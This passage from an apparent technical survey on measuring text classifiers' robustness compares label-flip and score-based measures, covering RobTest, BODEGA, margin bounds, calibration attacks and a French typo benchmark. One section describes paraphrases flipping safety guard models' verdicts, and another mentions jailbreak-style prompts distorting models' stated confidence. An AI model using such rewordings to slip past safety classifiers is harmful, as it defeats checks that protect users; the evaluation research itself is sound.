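Language models can also judge whether altered texts keep their original labels. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to classify texts that label-only searches had altered to fool BERT using few queries. On short film reviews, GPT-4o classified 91.5% of the originals correctly but gave the original label to only 60.6% to 66.2% of the altered texts, depending on the search. On news, it classified 89.4% of the originals correctly and gave the original label to 75.5% to 82.1% of the altered texts from three of the searches. This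 supports the suspicion that some of those searches' high success rates came from changing the correct label. But GPT-4o can also misclassify edited texts that are still valid, so the drop includes its own errors as well as invalid texts.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found no consistent relationship between individual language-model judges' scores and human ratings, and one judge's accuracy fell as low as 45% on some outputs. This is another reason to test a judge against people, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o's judgments here were wrong, because the judges in that study were deciding whether a reply was harmful, not checking a label.

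### Weighting by perturbation degree

RobTest keeps the doubtful texts but gives the most heavily changed ones less weight. Let $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ be a model's scores at $n$ perturbation degrees, from the highest degree to the lowest. The final score is $V_n$, where

$$V_1 = \theta_1, \qquad V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

Each step multiplies everything from the higher degrees by $\beta$. With five degrees and RobTest's setting of $\beta = 0.5$, the weights from the highest degree to the lowest are 0.0625, 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The table applies three values of $\beta$ to RoBERTa-base's worst-case scores for attacker-style typos on SST-2, with fixed rules.

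| | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at this degree | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 13.5 | 35.5 | |
| Weight, β = 0.2 | 0.0016 | 0.0064 | 0.032 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 30.6 |
| Weight, β = 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Weight, β = 0.8 | 0.4096 | 0.1024 | 0.128 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 9.6 |

Chen and colleagues' formula puts less weight on heavily changed texts when $\beta$ is smaller. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.2, for example, gives 80% of the weight to the lightest change and makes the model look more robust. Chen and colleagues write the opposite, that a smaller $\beta$ puts more emphasis on heavily changed texts, and they call this essential for high-stakes applications. An evaluator who wants that emphasis needs a larger $\beta$.

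The weighting helps some kinds of change much more than others. Applying the $\beta = 0.5$ weights to the human validity ratings raises average validity from 45% to 75% for attacker-style typos. For synonyms it rises only from 25% to 34%, because most of the successful texts are invalid even at the lowest degree. The weighting does nothing useful for inflection, since nearly all of those texts are valid at every degree. Chen and colleagues suggest using the human ratings as weights, which would fix this.

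Whether changing more of a text makes it less valid also depends on how validity is judged. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the share of words changed had no effect on whether people gave the correct label, although larger changes preserved less of the meaning.

### Multiplying success by similarity

Przybyła and colleagues avoid a fixed similarity threshold because they see no easy way to choose one that guarantees the label survives. Their benchmark, BODEGA, instead gives each attack a score between 0 and 1:

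$$B(x, x') = C \times S(x, x') \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{lev}(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)}\right)$$

$C$ is 1 if the predicted label changes and 0 otherwise. $S$ is the similarity in meaning, measured with BLEURT, a model trained to compare sentences. The last factor is the similarity in spelling, where $\text{lev}$ is the edit distance and the bars denote length in characters. BODEGA averages the result over all attacked texts, so a higher score means a more successful attack.

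One of their examples changes "approaching" to "coming" in "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" This takes seven character edits in a 67-character text, so the spelling factor is 0.90. If the BLEURT score were 0.9, a flip would score 0.81.

If changing "love" to "hate" were the only edit to the review, it would alter three of 104 characters, for a spelling factor of 0.97, so only BLEURT could lower the score much. BLEURT's training included contradictions, which should help. But even if BLEURT gave 0.5, the attack would score 0.49 for a text that the classifier labelled correctly. The problem can be worse in long texts, because BODEGA averages BLEURT scores over sentences. If one sentence in a 20-sentence article scored 0.2 and the rest scored 1, the average would be 0.96.

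Because the combined score is a product, very different attacks can also receive the same score. An attack that flips the predictions for half of the texts with an average similarity of 0.9 scores 0.45, and so does one that flips 90% of them with an average similarity of 0.5. Przybyła and colleagues therefore report the three components alongside the combined score.

### Invalid texts distort the worst case most

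If a rule produces an invalid text 5% of the time, a perfect classifier will correctly change its label on exactly those texts, and the evaluation will count each change as an error. The average estimate will be 95%, only five points too low. But with 100 independent versions per text, the chance of at least one invalid version is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 0.994, so the worst-case estimate will be 0.6%. With ten versions, it will be 60%.

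Invalid versions probably cluster in texts whose label depends on one or two words, so they would distort a worst-case estimate less than if they were spread evenly. A text with several versions that flip the prediction is still a real failure if even one of them is valid, so an evaluator can't correct the estimate by multiplying it by a validity rate.

Invalid texts may partly explain why RobTest's rules usually gave a lower worst-case estimate than its search. They can explain little of the gap for attacker-style typos at a degree of 0.05, because annotators accepted 96% of the successful texts. For synonyms, annotators rejected more than half, so some of the gap may come from random draws that hit an invalid synonym.

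### Does a search select more invalid texts than rules do?

In either setting, invalid texts make up a larger share of flips than of all perturbed texts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 perturbed texts are invalid, and a classifier correctly changes its label on 40 of those and wrongly changes it on 38 of the 950 valid ones. Invalid texts are then 5% of all the texts but 51% of the flips. RobTest's validity figures cover only texts that flipped the model's label, so they probably understate the share of all perturbed texts that are valid.

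*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) shows this effect in texts that people altered to fool a classifier. The sentiment stayed the same in 58% of the successful attempts and 90% of the unsuccessful ones.

A search can also produce invalid texts because it targets the words that most affect the classifier's prediction. For a good sentiment classifier, these are words like "love", which also affect the correct label, and the most damaging replacement is more likely to be "hate" than "adore".

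It is still unknown whether this makes search-made texts less valid in practice than rule-made ones. Chen and colleagues don't state which setting produced the texts their annotators rated, and Chiang and Lee did not analyze the order in which attacks choose words. Morris and colleagues compared two searches under the same strict limits on short film reviews. A genetic search, which evolves a population of candidate texts, used 4,432 queries per text, and TextFooler's search used 27. People gave the texts almost equal ratings for preserving meaning, 4.11 for the genetic search and 4.06 for TextFooler's. Using far more queries did not make the texts worse under strict limits, but neither method was rule-based.

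Rules have a practical advantage because people need to check only once the texts they produce. Gui and colleagues had people rate the plausibility and grammar of each TextFlint transformation, and they use the ratings to attach a confidence score to every evaluation result. An evaluator who uses a search has to collect new ratings for every model to get the same assurance.

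## How does a change in score relate to a change in label?

Suppose people have confirmed that a perturbed text keeps its correct label. A model's scores for it will almost always differ a little from its scores for the original, but the predicted label usually stays the same. Whether a change in the scores changes the predicted label depends on how close the original scores were to the decision boundary and on which scores changed.

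### Ways to measure a change in score

Misspelling the romantic comedy review lowers a classifier's probability for positive from 0.88 to 0.60. The table shows six ways to express this change. $p_k$ and $p'_k$ are the probabilities of category $k$ before and after the perturbation, $y$ is the category the model first predicted, and $c$ is the correct category. In the example, both $y$ and $c$ are positive.

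| Measure | Formula | Film review |
|---|---|---|
| Signed change | $p'_y - p_y$ | −0.28 |
| Absolute change | $\lvert p'_y - p_y \rvert$ | 0.28 |
| Total variation | $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \lvert p'_k - p_k \rvert$ | 0.28 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | $\sum_k p_k \ln (p_k / p'_k)$ | 0.20 |
| Change in log loss | $\ln p_c - \ln p'_c$ | 0.39 |
| Change in Brier score (two categories) | $(1-p'_c)^2 - (1-p_c)^2$ | 0.15 |

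Total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence compare the probabilities of all categories instead of just one. Only the changes in log loss and Brier score require correct labels. The absolute change and the two divergences count any movement as instability, even when the model starts with a wrong answer and moves towards the right one. In that case, the changes in log loss and Brier score are negative, indicating an improvement.

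Which changes count as large also depends on the measure. If the probability of the correct category falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the absolute change is 0.01 and the Brier score rises by 0.02, but the log loss rises by 0.69, more than it did for the film review. A few texts that the model gets confidently wrong can therefore account for most of an average change in log loss.

Positive and negative changes in score cancel when an evaluator averages them. If a perturbation raises half of the scores by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2, the average signed change is zero and the average absolute change is 0.2. The signed average is still the right choice for detecting a bias, such as a tendency to score comments as more toxic when they contain a particular name.

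When each text has several versions, an evaluator can also report the standard deviation or the range of the scores. If five versions of the review receive scores of 0.88, 0.85, 0.60, 0.82 and 0.86, the standard deviation is 0.10 and the range is 0.28. Adding versions never narrows the range, just as it never raises a worst-case estimate.

Some indices for large language models use scores for the same reason. *POSIX* (2024), which measures sensitivity to prompt wording, counts a model as sensitive if the likelihood of a response changes notably with the prompt.

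### Comparing only the top probabilities

A score measure can miss a label change if it compares only the model's confidence before and after the perturbation, whichever category has the highest probability each time. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) defines such a measure for image classifiers and points out this flaw. If a model goes from 70% positive to 70% negative, its confidence hasn't changed, so the measure is zero even though the label has flipped. But the probability of the original category has fallen by 0.40, and the total variation is also 0.40.

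Following the original category avoids this problem, but small changes in probability don't guarantee a good model. Kalita and Singh trained the last layer of a ten-category image classifier for only 50 steps. It was right 79% of the time, but its average confidence was 26%. Its probabilities were nearly uniform, so they hardly moved under perturbation. As a result, a score combining label stability with changes in confidence gave it 0.945, almost as high as the fully trained version's 0.955. Using total variation instead didn't reveal the problem either.

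### How far the logits must move to cause a flip

Kalita and Singh prove a simple link between labels and scores. Let $\gamma$ be the margin in logits and let $\Delta$ be the displacement, the list of changes in the logits. Its length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A flip is possible only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

To prove this, let $y$ be the original label and $j$ the label after the flip. Before the perturbation, the logit of $y$ is ahead of the logit of $j$ by at least $\gamma$. Afterwards, the logit of $j$ is at least as large, so it must have gained at least $\gamma$ on the other:

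$$\gamma \;\le\; \Delta_j - \Delta_y \;\le\; |\Delta_j| + |\Delta_y| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_j^2 + \Delta_y^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

The third step holds because $(a-b)^2$ is never negative, which implies $(a+b)^2 \le 2(a^2+b^2)$. The last step adds the squared changes for any other categories, which can't make the total smaller. The proof doesn't depend on the model or the perturbation, so it applies to text as well as images.

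Two invented cases show how the size of a score change can mislead.

| | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|
| Logits before | (2.0, 1.5) | (5.0, 1.0) |
| Logits after | (1.7, 1.8) | (3.0, 2.5) |
| Margin before | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| √2 × length of displacement | 0.60 | 3.54 |
| Probability of the first category | 0.622 → 0.475 | 0.982 → 0.622 |
| Drop in probability | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Flip? | Yes | No |

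The second text's probability drops more than twice as much, but its label stays the same. Its margin of 4.0 is larger than 3.54, so no displacement of that length, in any direction, could have flipped it. In the first text, the two logits move by equal amounts in opposite directions, which is the direction that needs the shortest displacement to flip a label.

The result reverses if the classifier assigns the first category only at a probability of 0.9 or more. The second text's label then changes, because its probability falls from 0.982 to 0.622. The first text's label doesn't, because its probability was below 0.9 from the start. For any threshold other than 0.5, the relevant distance is from the probability to that threshold, not the margin between the categories.

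The inequality doesn't hold in reverse. Moving the logits from (2.0, 1.5) to (5.0, 4.5) is a displacement of length 4.24, but it changes no probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (2024) also points out that, for classifiers in general, an arbitrarily small change in the predicted probabilities can change the label completely.

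With three or more categories, a label can flip even though the probability of the original category rises. Suppose the probabilities go from (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) to (0.42, 0.48, 0.10). The first category gains 0.02, but the second overtakes it. The signed change in the original category's probability would make this flip look like a small improvement, whereas the total variation is 0.15. The margin shows the flip as a change from a lead of 0.05 to a deficit of 0.06, provided the evaluator keeps measuring it for the original category.

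Experiments on text fit the inequality. Yu and colleagues found that labels flipped most often for the French texts with the smallest margins. *ProSA* (2024), a study of prompt sensitivity, found that language models' answers depended less on the prompt's wording when the models were more confident.

### Predicting stability from the margin

Checking the inequality for a text requires the displacement, which means running the model on the perturbed version, and at that point the evaluator can simply look at the label. Kalita and Singh therefore use it to build a rule that needs only the original margin:

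1. Perturb a separate set of inputs, which don't need correct labels.
2. For each input, take its longest displacement under any of the perturbations and multiply it by √2.
3. Choose a cutoff that most of these numbers don't exceed. With 99 inputs and an allowed error of 5%, the cutoff is the 95th smallest.
4. Certify a new input as stable if its margin is above the cutoff.

If the new input comes from the same source as the others, the chance that the rule certifies it and a perturbation then flips its label is at most 5%. The highest rate in any of the 84 runs was 0.3%. The rule is conservative, however, and certified only 23% of images on average, with a range of 1.2% to 63.5% across combinations of dataset and model type.

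The derivation is not specific to images, so an evaluator could apply the rule to typos or synonyms. The guarantee would cover only the kinds of edit in the first step, not others an attacker might use, and it could fail if the new texts differed from the old ones.

### Small changes in score, large changes in label

Prabhakaran and colleagues' Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis measures changes in both score and label for the same texts. They took 1,000 comments from each of four sources: Facebook posts by politicians, Facebook posts by other public figures, Reddit, and the forums of the fitness site Fitocracy. Each comment had at most 50 words and contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she". They replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures, one at a time, and ran a toxicity model and a sentiment model on every version.

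Let $f(x)$ be a model's score for the original comment and $f(x_n)$ its score for the version with name $n$. They calculated four numbers:

- Score sensitivity, for one name: the average of $f(x_n) - f(x)$ over comments.
- Score deviation: the standard deviation of $f(x_n)$ over names, averaged over comments.
- Score range: the highest $f(x_n)$ minus the lowest, averaged over comments.
- Label distance: the difference between the set of comments that the model labels toxic before the swap and the set it labels toxic afterwards, averaged over names.

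The toxicity scores, which run from 0 to 1, had a deviation of about 0.02 and a range of 0.10 to 0.12. On Reddit comments, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. The sentiment scores, which run from −1 to 1, had a deviation of 0.07 to 0.08. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude from this that the sentiment model is much more sensitive to names, but its scale is also twice as wide. Halving the sentiment scores to match the toxicity scale reduces the ratio between the two deviations from about 3 to about 1.6.

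A deviation of 0.02 sounds harmless, yet the label distance for toxicity was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. Part of the explanation is how the measure works. Label distance is a Jaccard distance. If $A$ is the set of comments labeled toxic before the swap and $B$ is the set labeled toxic afterwards, it equals

$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{\text{number of flips}}{|A \cup B|}$$

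The flip rate divides the same number of flips by all comments, including those the model never labels toxic. Usually, most comments aren't toxic, so the label distance is much larger than the flip rate.

Take 1,000 comments, of which 50 score above a threshold of 0.5. Suppose 50 comments lie evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, so that ten have scores between 0.50 and 0.52 and another ten between 0.48 and 0.50. A name swap moves every score by 0.02, half of them up and half down. Five of the ten comments just above the threshold lose the toxic label, and five of the ten just below gain it. These ten flips give three very different figures:

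| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate over all comments | 10 / 1,000 | 1% |
| Share of toxic comments that lose the label | 5 / 50 | 10% |
| Label distance | 10 / 55 | 0.18 |

Prabhakaran and colleagues say their result roughly suggests that 10% to 40% of the sentences labeled toxic could flip. The label distance counts comments that gain the toxic label as well as those that lose it, so it is always at least as large as the share of toxic comments that lose the label. In this example, it is almost twice as large. The result therefore shows that name swaps change a substantial part of what the model flags, but not that 40% of flagged comments would lose the label.

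The researchers were surprised that the label distance remained high at high thresholds, even though scores moved less for comments that were already highly toxic (the correlation was −0.48). The formula also helps explain this result. Few comments score above a high threshold, so a handful of flips is enough to make the distance large. For example, if the model flags five of 1,000 comments before the swap and five afterwards, with four in common, only two comments have flipped, but the label distance is 0.33.

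The analysis assumes that a name shouldn't affect the score. Prabhakaran and colleagues note an exception, which is that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should receive very different sentiment scores. Their averages over many comments are less vulnerable to such cases than any single label flip.

### When confident predictions flip

Rewording a text can change its label even when its original score is far from the threshold. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models, which judge whether a chatbot's reply is safe. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe at a threshold of 0.5.

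The researchers had a small language model paraphrase many replies and counted a reply as flipped if at least one paraphrase changed its label. They grouped the replies by original score:

| Original safety score | Replies with at least one flip, across the six models |
|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 (confidently safe) | 0.06% to 0.8% |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 24% to 83% |
| 0 to 0.25 (confidently unsafe) | 36% to 75% |

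The top and bottom groups are equally far from the threshold, but labels flip far more often in the bottom group. If these flips are real errors, distance from the threshold is a poor guide to stability for these models, because paraphrasing moves the scores of unsafe replies much further than those of safe ones.

There are two reasons for caution. Some of the rates in the bottom group are exactly 50%, 60% or 75%, which suggests that the group contains few replies. Some paraphrases may have made a reply safer. In one example, "Don't let anyone in." becomes "Prevent any unauthorized access.", and the score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. The paraphrase sounds like security advice, so the new label may be right. The language model that wrote the paraphrases also checked that they kept the original meaning. When it was tested on a standard set of sentence pairs, people rated only 64% of the pairs it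 accepted very similar.

Grouping replies by score also creates a problem, because rescaling the scores with a single temperature moves replies between groups without changing any label at a threshold of 0.5. For the ShieldGemma guard models, rescaling reduced the flip rate in the middle group from about 50% to 3% without removing any flips. Evaluators should therefore compare models by their overall flip rate as well as by group.

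Pinneri and Louizos also trained the models to give all paraphrases of a reply similar scores. When the target was the average score, the smaller models' flip rate in the middle group fell to 3%, but their accuracy on a separate safety test fell by 1.3 points. Training towards the average seems to have pushed scores towards "safe" and away from the threshold. With a more cautious target, 32% of the middle group still had flips, but accuracy rose by 2.4 points.

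### Does stability reveal errors that confidence misses?

Some evaluators also use stability to decide which predictions to trust, because a prediction that stays the same under every typo seems more likely to be right than one that flips. But if flips mostly happen where the margin is small, the original confidence may already provide this information, and it takes one query instead of many.

Kalita and Singh tested this on images, using six mild changes such as a slight blur or a two-degree rotation. For each image, they averaged label stability, the share of changes that left the label unchanged, with a score for how little the confidence moved. They used AUROC to measure how well this average separated right predictions from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

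| Signal | AUROC, pre-trained convolutional networks |
|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.876 |
| Stability of label and confidence combined | 0.819 |
| Stability of the label alone | 0.700 |

The combined score was 0.057 worse than confidence alone and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, where a second measure would be most useful, label stability was no better than chance (0.508). Adding label stability to a model that already used confidence and margin improved AUROC by 0.001.

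The inequality suggests why, since a flip depends on the margin and the displacement, and the original output already contains the margin. Stability can add information only if wrong predictions move further than right ones with the same margin. When Kalita and Singh compared images with similar margins, displacement separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of only 0.515.

A wrong prediction can also be very stable. In one experiment, 98% of the training images for two of ten categories were removed. The model then recognised images from those two categories only 9% of the time, but on average 82% of its predictions for them stayed the same after each change. It had learned to choose the common categories, and it kept choosing them when small changes were made.

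Stability helped when something corrupted the confidence itself. On images with added noise, the combined score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. It also separated deliberately altered images from the originals, with an AUROC of 0.83 at the smallest alteration. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.37 because the attack makes the model confident in the wrong category.

Both gains have limits. Under noise, stability improved on confidence only with labeled examples of similar noise to learn from. An attacker who knew about the stability check could evade it, reducing its AUROC to 0.09. However, only 6% of those attacks still changed the label, compared with 98% of ordinary attacks.

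Blurring was the most useful change for noisy images. It partly removes the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. The closest equivalent for text might be to correct the spelling and see whether the label changes. This test differs from adding more typos, and the image results don't show whether it would work.

### The evidence from text

*Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) compared ways of deciding when a model should decline to answer on language tasks. Across 17 datasets, no method consistently did better than using the model's highest probability as its confidence, even though the alternatives used extra data or computation.

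More recent studies measure stability under rewording directly, though each asks a slightly different question. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, gave language models factual statements to complete from a fixed set of answers, with five wordings of each. They compared several estimates of confidence using the Brier score, where lower is better. These are the results for three of the models:

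| Estimate | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | OPT-125M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, one wording | 0.130 | 0.155 | 0.241 |
| Margin, one wording | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.186 |
| Share of the five wordings with the same answer | 0.110 | 0.153 | 0.273 |
| Average confidence over the five wordings | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.130 |

Counting how many wordings gave the same answer was better than using the margin from one wording for 12 of the 25 models in the full results and worse for 13. Averaging the confidence across wordings, with zero for any that produced a different answer, was best for every model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the count and the average judge an answer chosen from all five wordings. Kissling and colleagues describe choosing the answer with the lowest confidence. If that isn't a misprint, it would produce more wrong answers and so favour estimates that tend to be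 low.

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, come closer to testing whether variation in scores can help detect errors. They asked seven models whether images, some accompanied by text, were unsafe, using 15 wordings of the instruction. The standard deviation of an input's scores across these wordings averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and dataset, and the models made more mistakes on the inputs whose scores varied most.

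However, Weng and colleagues found that an average score close to 0.5 was generally a better warning sign than variation. They ranked the inputs by three signals and measured how many errors remained after setting aside the most doubtful ones. Over the widest range of cutoffs, closeness to 0.5 worked best in 11 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, the standard deviation in two, and the margin from a single wording in one. The rewordings were useful here mainly because averaging over them gave a better score.

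The image experiments show the same pattern. For networks trained directly on the test's image categories, average confidence over several shifted or mirrored versions of an image detected errors better than confidence on the original image (AUROC 0.939 versus 0.920). An evaluator who already has several versions of a text will therefore probably learn more about which predictions to trust by averaging their scores than by counting label flips.

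The strongest evidence for stability comes from *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026), in which Bao, Cui and colleagues gave language models seven versions of each mathematics problem and measured how often pairs of answers agreed. In one example, a model that had answered the original problem correctly gave two correct answers, three identical wrong ones and two unreadable ones across the seven versions. Four of the 21 pairs agree, so the inconsistency is 17/21, or 0.81.

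A model's inconsistency on a problem predicted fairly well how many other models failed on it. The rank correlation was 0.56 on one dataset and 0.53 on the other, compared with 0.26 and 0.24 for the model's average uncertainty per token. Among problems the model answered correctly, the correlation for inconsistency was still 0.55 and 0.42, so inconsistency reflects more than whether the model was right.

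That is still not evidence that it detects a model's own errors better than confidence does. Token uncertainty is also a weak baseline for long answers. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) explains that a low token probability may only mean that a sentence could continue in several good ways. This is less of a problem for a classifier that chooses from a fixed list of labels. In the study by Bao and colleagues, the variety among repeated answers had correlations of 0.51 on both datasets, so much of the benefit may come from asking several times rather than from rewording the question.

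None of these studies repeats the decisive step of the image experiments, which compared right and wrong predictions with the same margin. An evaluator could do this with any rule-based evaluation that saved the scores, by sorting the texts into narrow bands by original margin and checking whether, within each band, the scores of wrongly classified texts moved further than those of correctly classified texts. There is some reason to expect a different result for text than for images, because paraphrasing moved the guard models' scores much more for unsafe replies than for safe replies at a similar distance from the threshold.

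## When do changed labels and changed scores rank models differently?

Label measures and score measures disagree most under calibration attacks, which distort a model's confidence without changing its label. These attacks have a flip rate of zero by design. The two kinds of measure disagree less on ordinary writing errors, and some of that disagreement is within sampling error.

### Attacks that leave every label in place

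In the image experiments of Obadinma and colleagues, the main attack program makes a small change to an image and queries the model. It keeps the change only if the label stays the same and the confidence moves in the intended direction. Two versions of the attack combine the underconfidence and overconfidence versions. Maximum miscalibration lowers the model's confidence in right predictions and raises its confidence in wrong ones, and the random version moves the confidence for each image towards a random target.

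The table shows results for two common types of image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, computed within groups of predictions with similar confidence.

| Attack | ResNet-50, average confidence | ResNet-50, calibration error | ViT, average confidence | ViT, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 | 0.882 | 0.064 |
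| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 | 0.404 | 0.572 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.974 | 0.043 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.616 |
| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.471 | 0.549 |

Accuracy stays at 88.1% for ResNet-50 and 93.5% for ViT in every row. ViT therefore does better on a label measure, but ResNet-50 has slightly lower calibration error after the underconfidence attack. ViT's higher accuracy partly explains this reversal, because when an attack lowers two models to similar confidence, the more accurate one has the larger gap between confidence and accuracy.

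The overconfidence attack improved ViT's calibration, because ViT's confidence had been lower than its accuracy. An evaluator who recorded the absolute change in score would count the same rise in confidence as damage.

The number of categories limits how bad calibration can get. Suppose a model with $K$ categories is right on a share $q$ of inputs. At worst, its wrong predictions all have a confidence of 1, which contributes $1-q$ to the calibration error. Its right predictions have the lowest possible confidence, $1/K$, which contributes $q(1-1/K)$. The total is

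$$(1-q) + q\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) = 1-\frac{q}{K}$$

With ResNet-50's accuracy and 100 categories, this limit is 0.99. With the same accuracy and two categories, as in a spam filter, it is 0.56, because confidence in the predicted label can't fall below 50%. The image figures therefore overstate what an attack could do to most binary text classifiers.

Calibrating ResNet-50 beforehand with a temperature fitted on ordinary images didn't protect it from the maximum attack. Its calibration error afterward was 0.643, no better than without the temperature. A single temperature rescales every prediction the same way, but the attack shifts the model's confidence in opposite directions for right and wrong predictions.

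The closest evidence on text comes from Obadinma and Zhu, who attacked models' stated confidence with jailbreak-style prompts and word changes. Most of the defences they tried were ineffective or made things worse. The attacks could also change the answer, so they don't show how far an attacker could move a text classifier's confidence while keeping the label fixed.

### Ordinary writing errors in French

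Everyday spelling mistakes are a fairer test of whether the two kinds of measure disagree in normal use, because nobody chooses them to keep a model's label unchanged. Yu and colleagues compared the two kinds of measure on French versions of seven tasks: rating product reviews, inference between sentences, reading comprehension, choosing the best continuation of a text, mathematics, moral judgment, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

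The benchmark has 4,200 triplets, 600 for each task. A triplet consists of an original question, a lightly altered version, and a more heavily altered version that keeps all the light edits and changes at least one more word. Each triplet uses one of three rules. The first drops apostrophes, changing about 2.5% of the words in the light version and 5% in the heavy one. The second removes accents, and the third replaces letters with neighbours on a French keyboard. Both change about 5% of the words in the light version and 10% in the heavy one. All three rules leave numbers and the words a question asks about unchanged, and skip listed cases where an edit would produce a different French word.

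Two language models screened every triplet for changes that affected the answer. Three people with at least upper-intermediate French then reviewed the triplets that either model had flagged or failed to assess, along with a random 5% of the triplets. Yu and colleagues replaced four triplets after this review. They used 3,360 triplets for testing and 840 for fitting temperatures.

The table shows how six open models' results changed from the original texts to the heavily altered ones. The flip rate includes changes from one wrong answer to another. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and the Brier score here sums the squared probability errors over all possible answers.

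| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Flip rate (%) | Rise in log loss | Rise in Brier score | Drop in probability of correct answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.79 | 5.89 | 0.0271 | 0.0183 | 1.61 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.31 | 4.91 | 0.0180 | 0.0095 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.68 | 4.49 | 0.0235 | 0.0128 | 1.53 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.34 | 11.52 | 0.0065 | 0.0108 | 1.40 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.16 | 6.67 | 0.0177 | 0.0137 | 1.29 |
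| Gemma-3-27B | 0.63 | 5.36 | 0.0238 | 0.0103 | 0.84 |

Qwen3-32B lost about half as much accuracy as Qwen3-14B, but its log loss rose more. Its Brier score and probability of the correct answer also worsened more. Gemma-3-27B likewise lost less accuracy than Gemma-3-12B while its log loss rose more, but its other two score measures worsened less, so this reversal depends on the choice of score measure. Log loss gives the most weight to confident mistakes, and Gemma-3-27B was the most overconfident of the six models, judging by the temperature needed to calibrate it.

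Gemma-3-4B had by far the highest flip rate but the smallest rise in log loss. Many of its flips cancelled out, since 5.30% of questions went from right to wrong and 3.96% from wrong to right. The edits also reduced the share of questions that it got wrong with at least 80% confidence, from 24.6% to 23.3%, which lowers log loss.

### Why the measures can disagree, and how sure the reversal is

Most of the correct answers that become wrong come from a small group of borderline questions. Yu and colleagues took the questions that each model first answered correctly and sorted them into quarters by margin. On the heavily altered texts, the quarter with the smallest margins contained between 63% (Gemma-3-4B) and 94% (Qwen3-32B) of the flips from right to wrong. Accuracy loss therefore depends mainly on how many questions a model has near the decision boundary, while log loss can change on every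 question. A larger model with fewer borderline questions can keep more labels than a smaller model even if its probabilities change just as much.

The reversals between models are well within sampling error, however. These are the 95% confidence intervals for the change from original to heavily altered texts:

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Rise in log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.66 to 1.99 | 0.0096 to 0.0265 |
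| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 to 1.37 | 0.0174 to 0.0296 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.33 to 1.97 | 0.0006 to 0.0350 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.09 to 1.36 | 0.0052 to 0.0427 |

If we treat the errors of the two Qwen models as independent, the models differ by about 1.3 standard errors in accuracy and 1.0 in log loss. The Gemma models differ by about 1.0 and 0.5. Both models in each pair answered the same questions, so a proper test would resample the questions for both together, but Yu and colleagues tested each model only against itself.

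The disagreement within Qwen3-32B is much better supported. After correction for multiple comparisons, its rise in log loss is statistically significant, but its drop in accuracy isn't. A score-based measure can detect an effect too small to show in the labels for the same 3,360 questions.

It is still unclear whether the reversal would remain after calibration, because Yu and colleagues report calibrated scores for the altered test texts but not for the originals. Calibration hardly changed the rise in log loss from lightly to heavily altered texts, which was 0.010 before calibration and 0.011 after for Qwen3-14B, and 0.009 both times for Qwen3-32B. This gives only a hint, because the reversal comes from the step between the original and the lightly altered texts. From light to heavy edits, the larger model's log loss didn't rise more than the smaller model's, even before calibration.

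Calibration affects the models' ranking much more clearly when they are ranked by their results on the altered texts than when they are ranked by how much those results changed. The table shows results for the heavily altered texts.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Log loss | Log loss after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 79.97 | 0.529 | 0.517 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.04 | 0.897 | 0.605 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.08 | 0.589 | 0.576 |
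| Gemma-3-12B | 74.70 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.17 | 0.681 | 0.675 |
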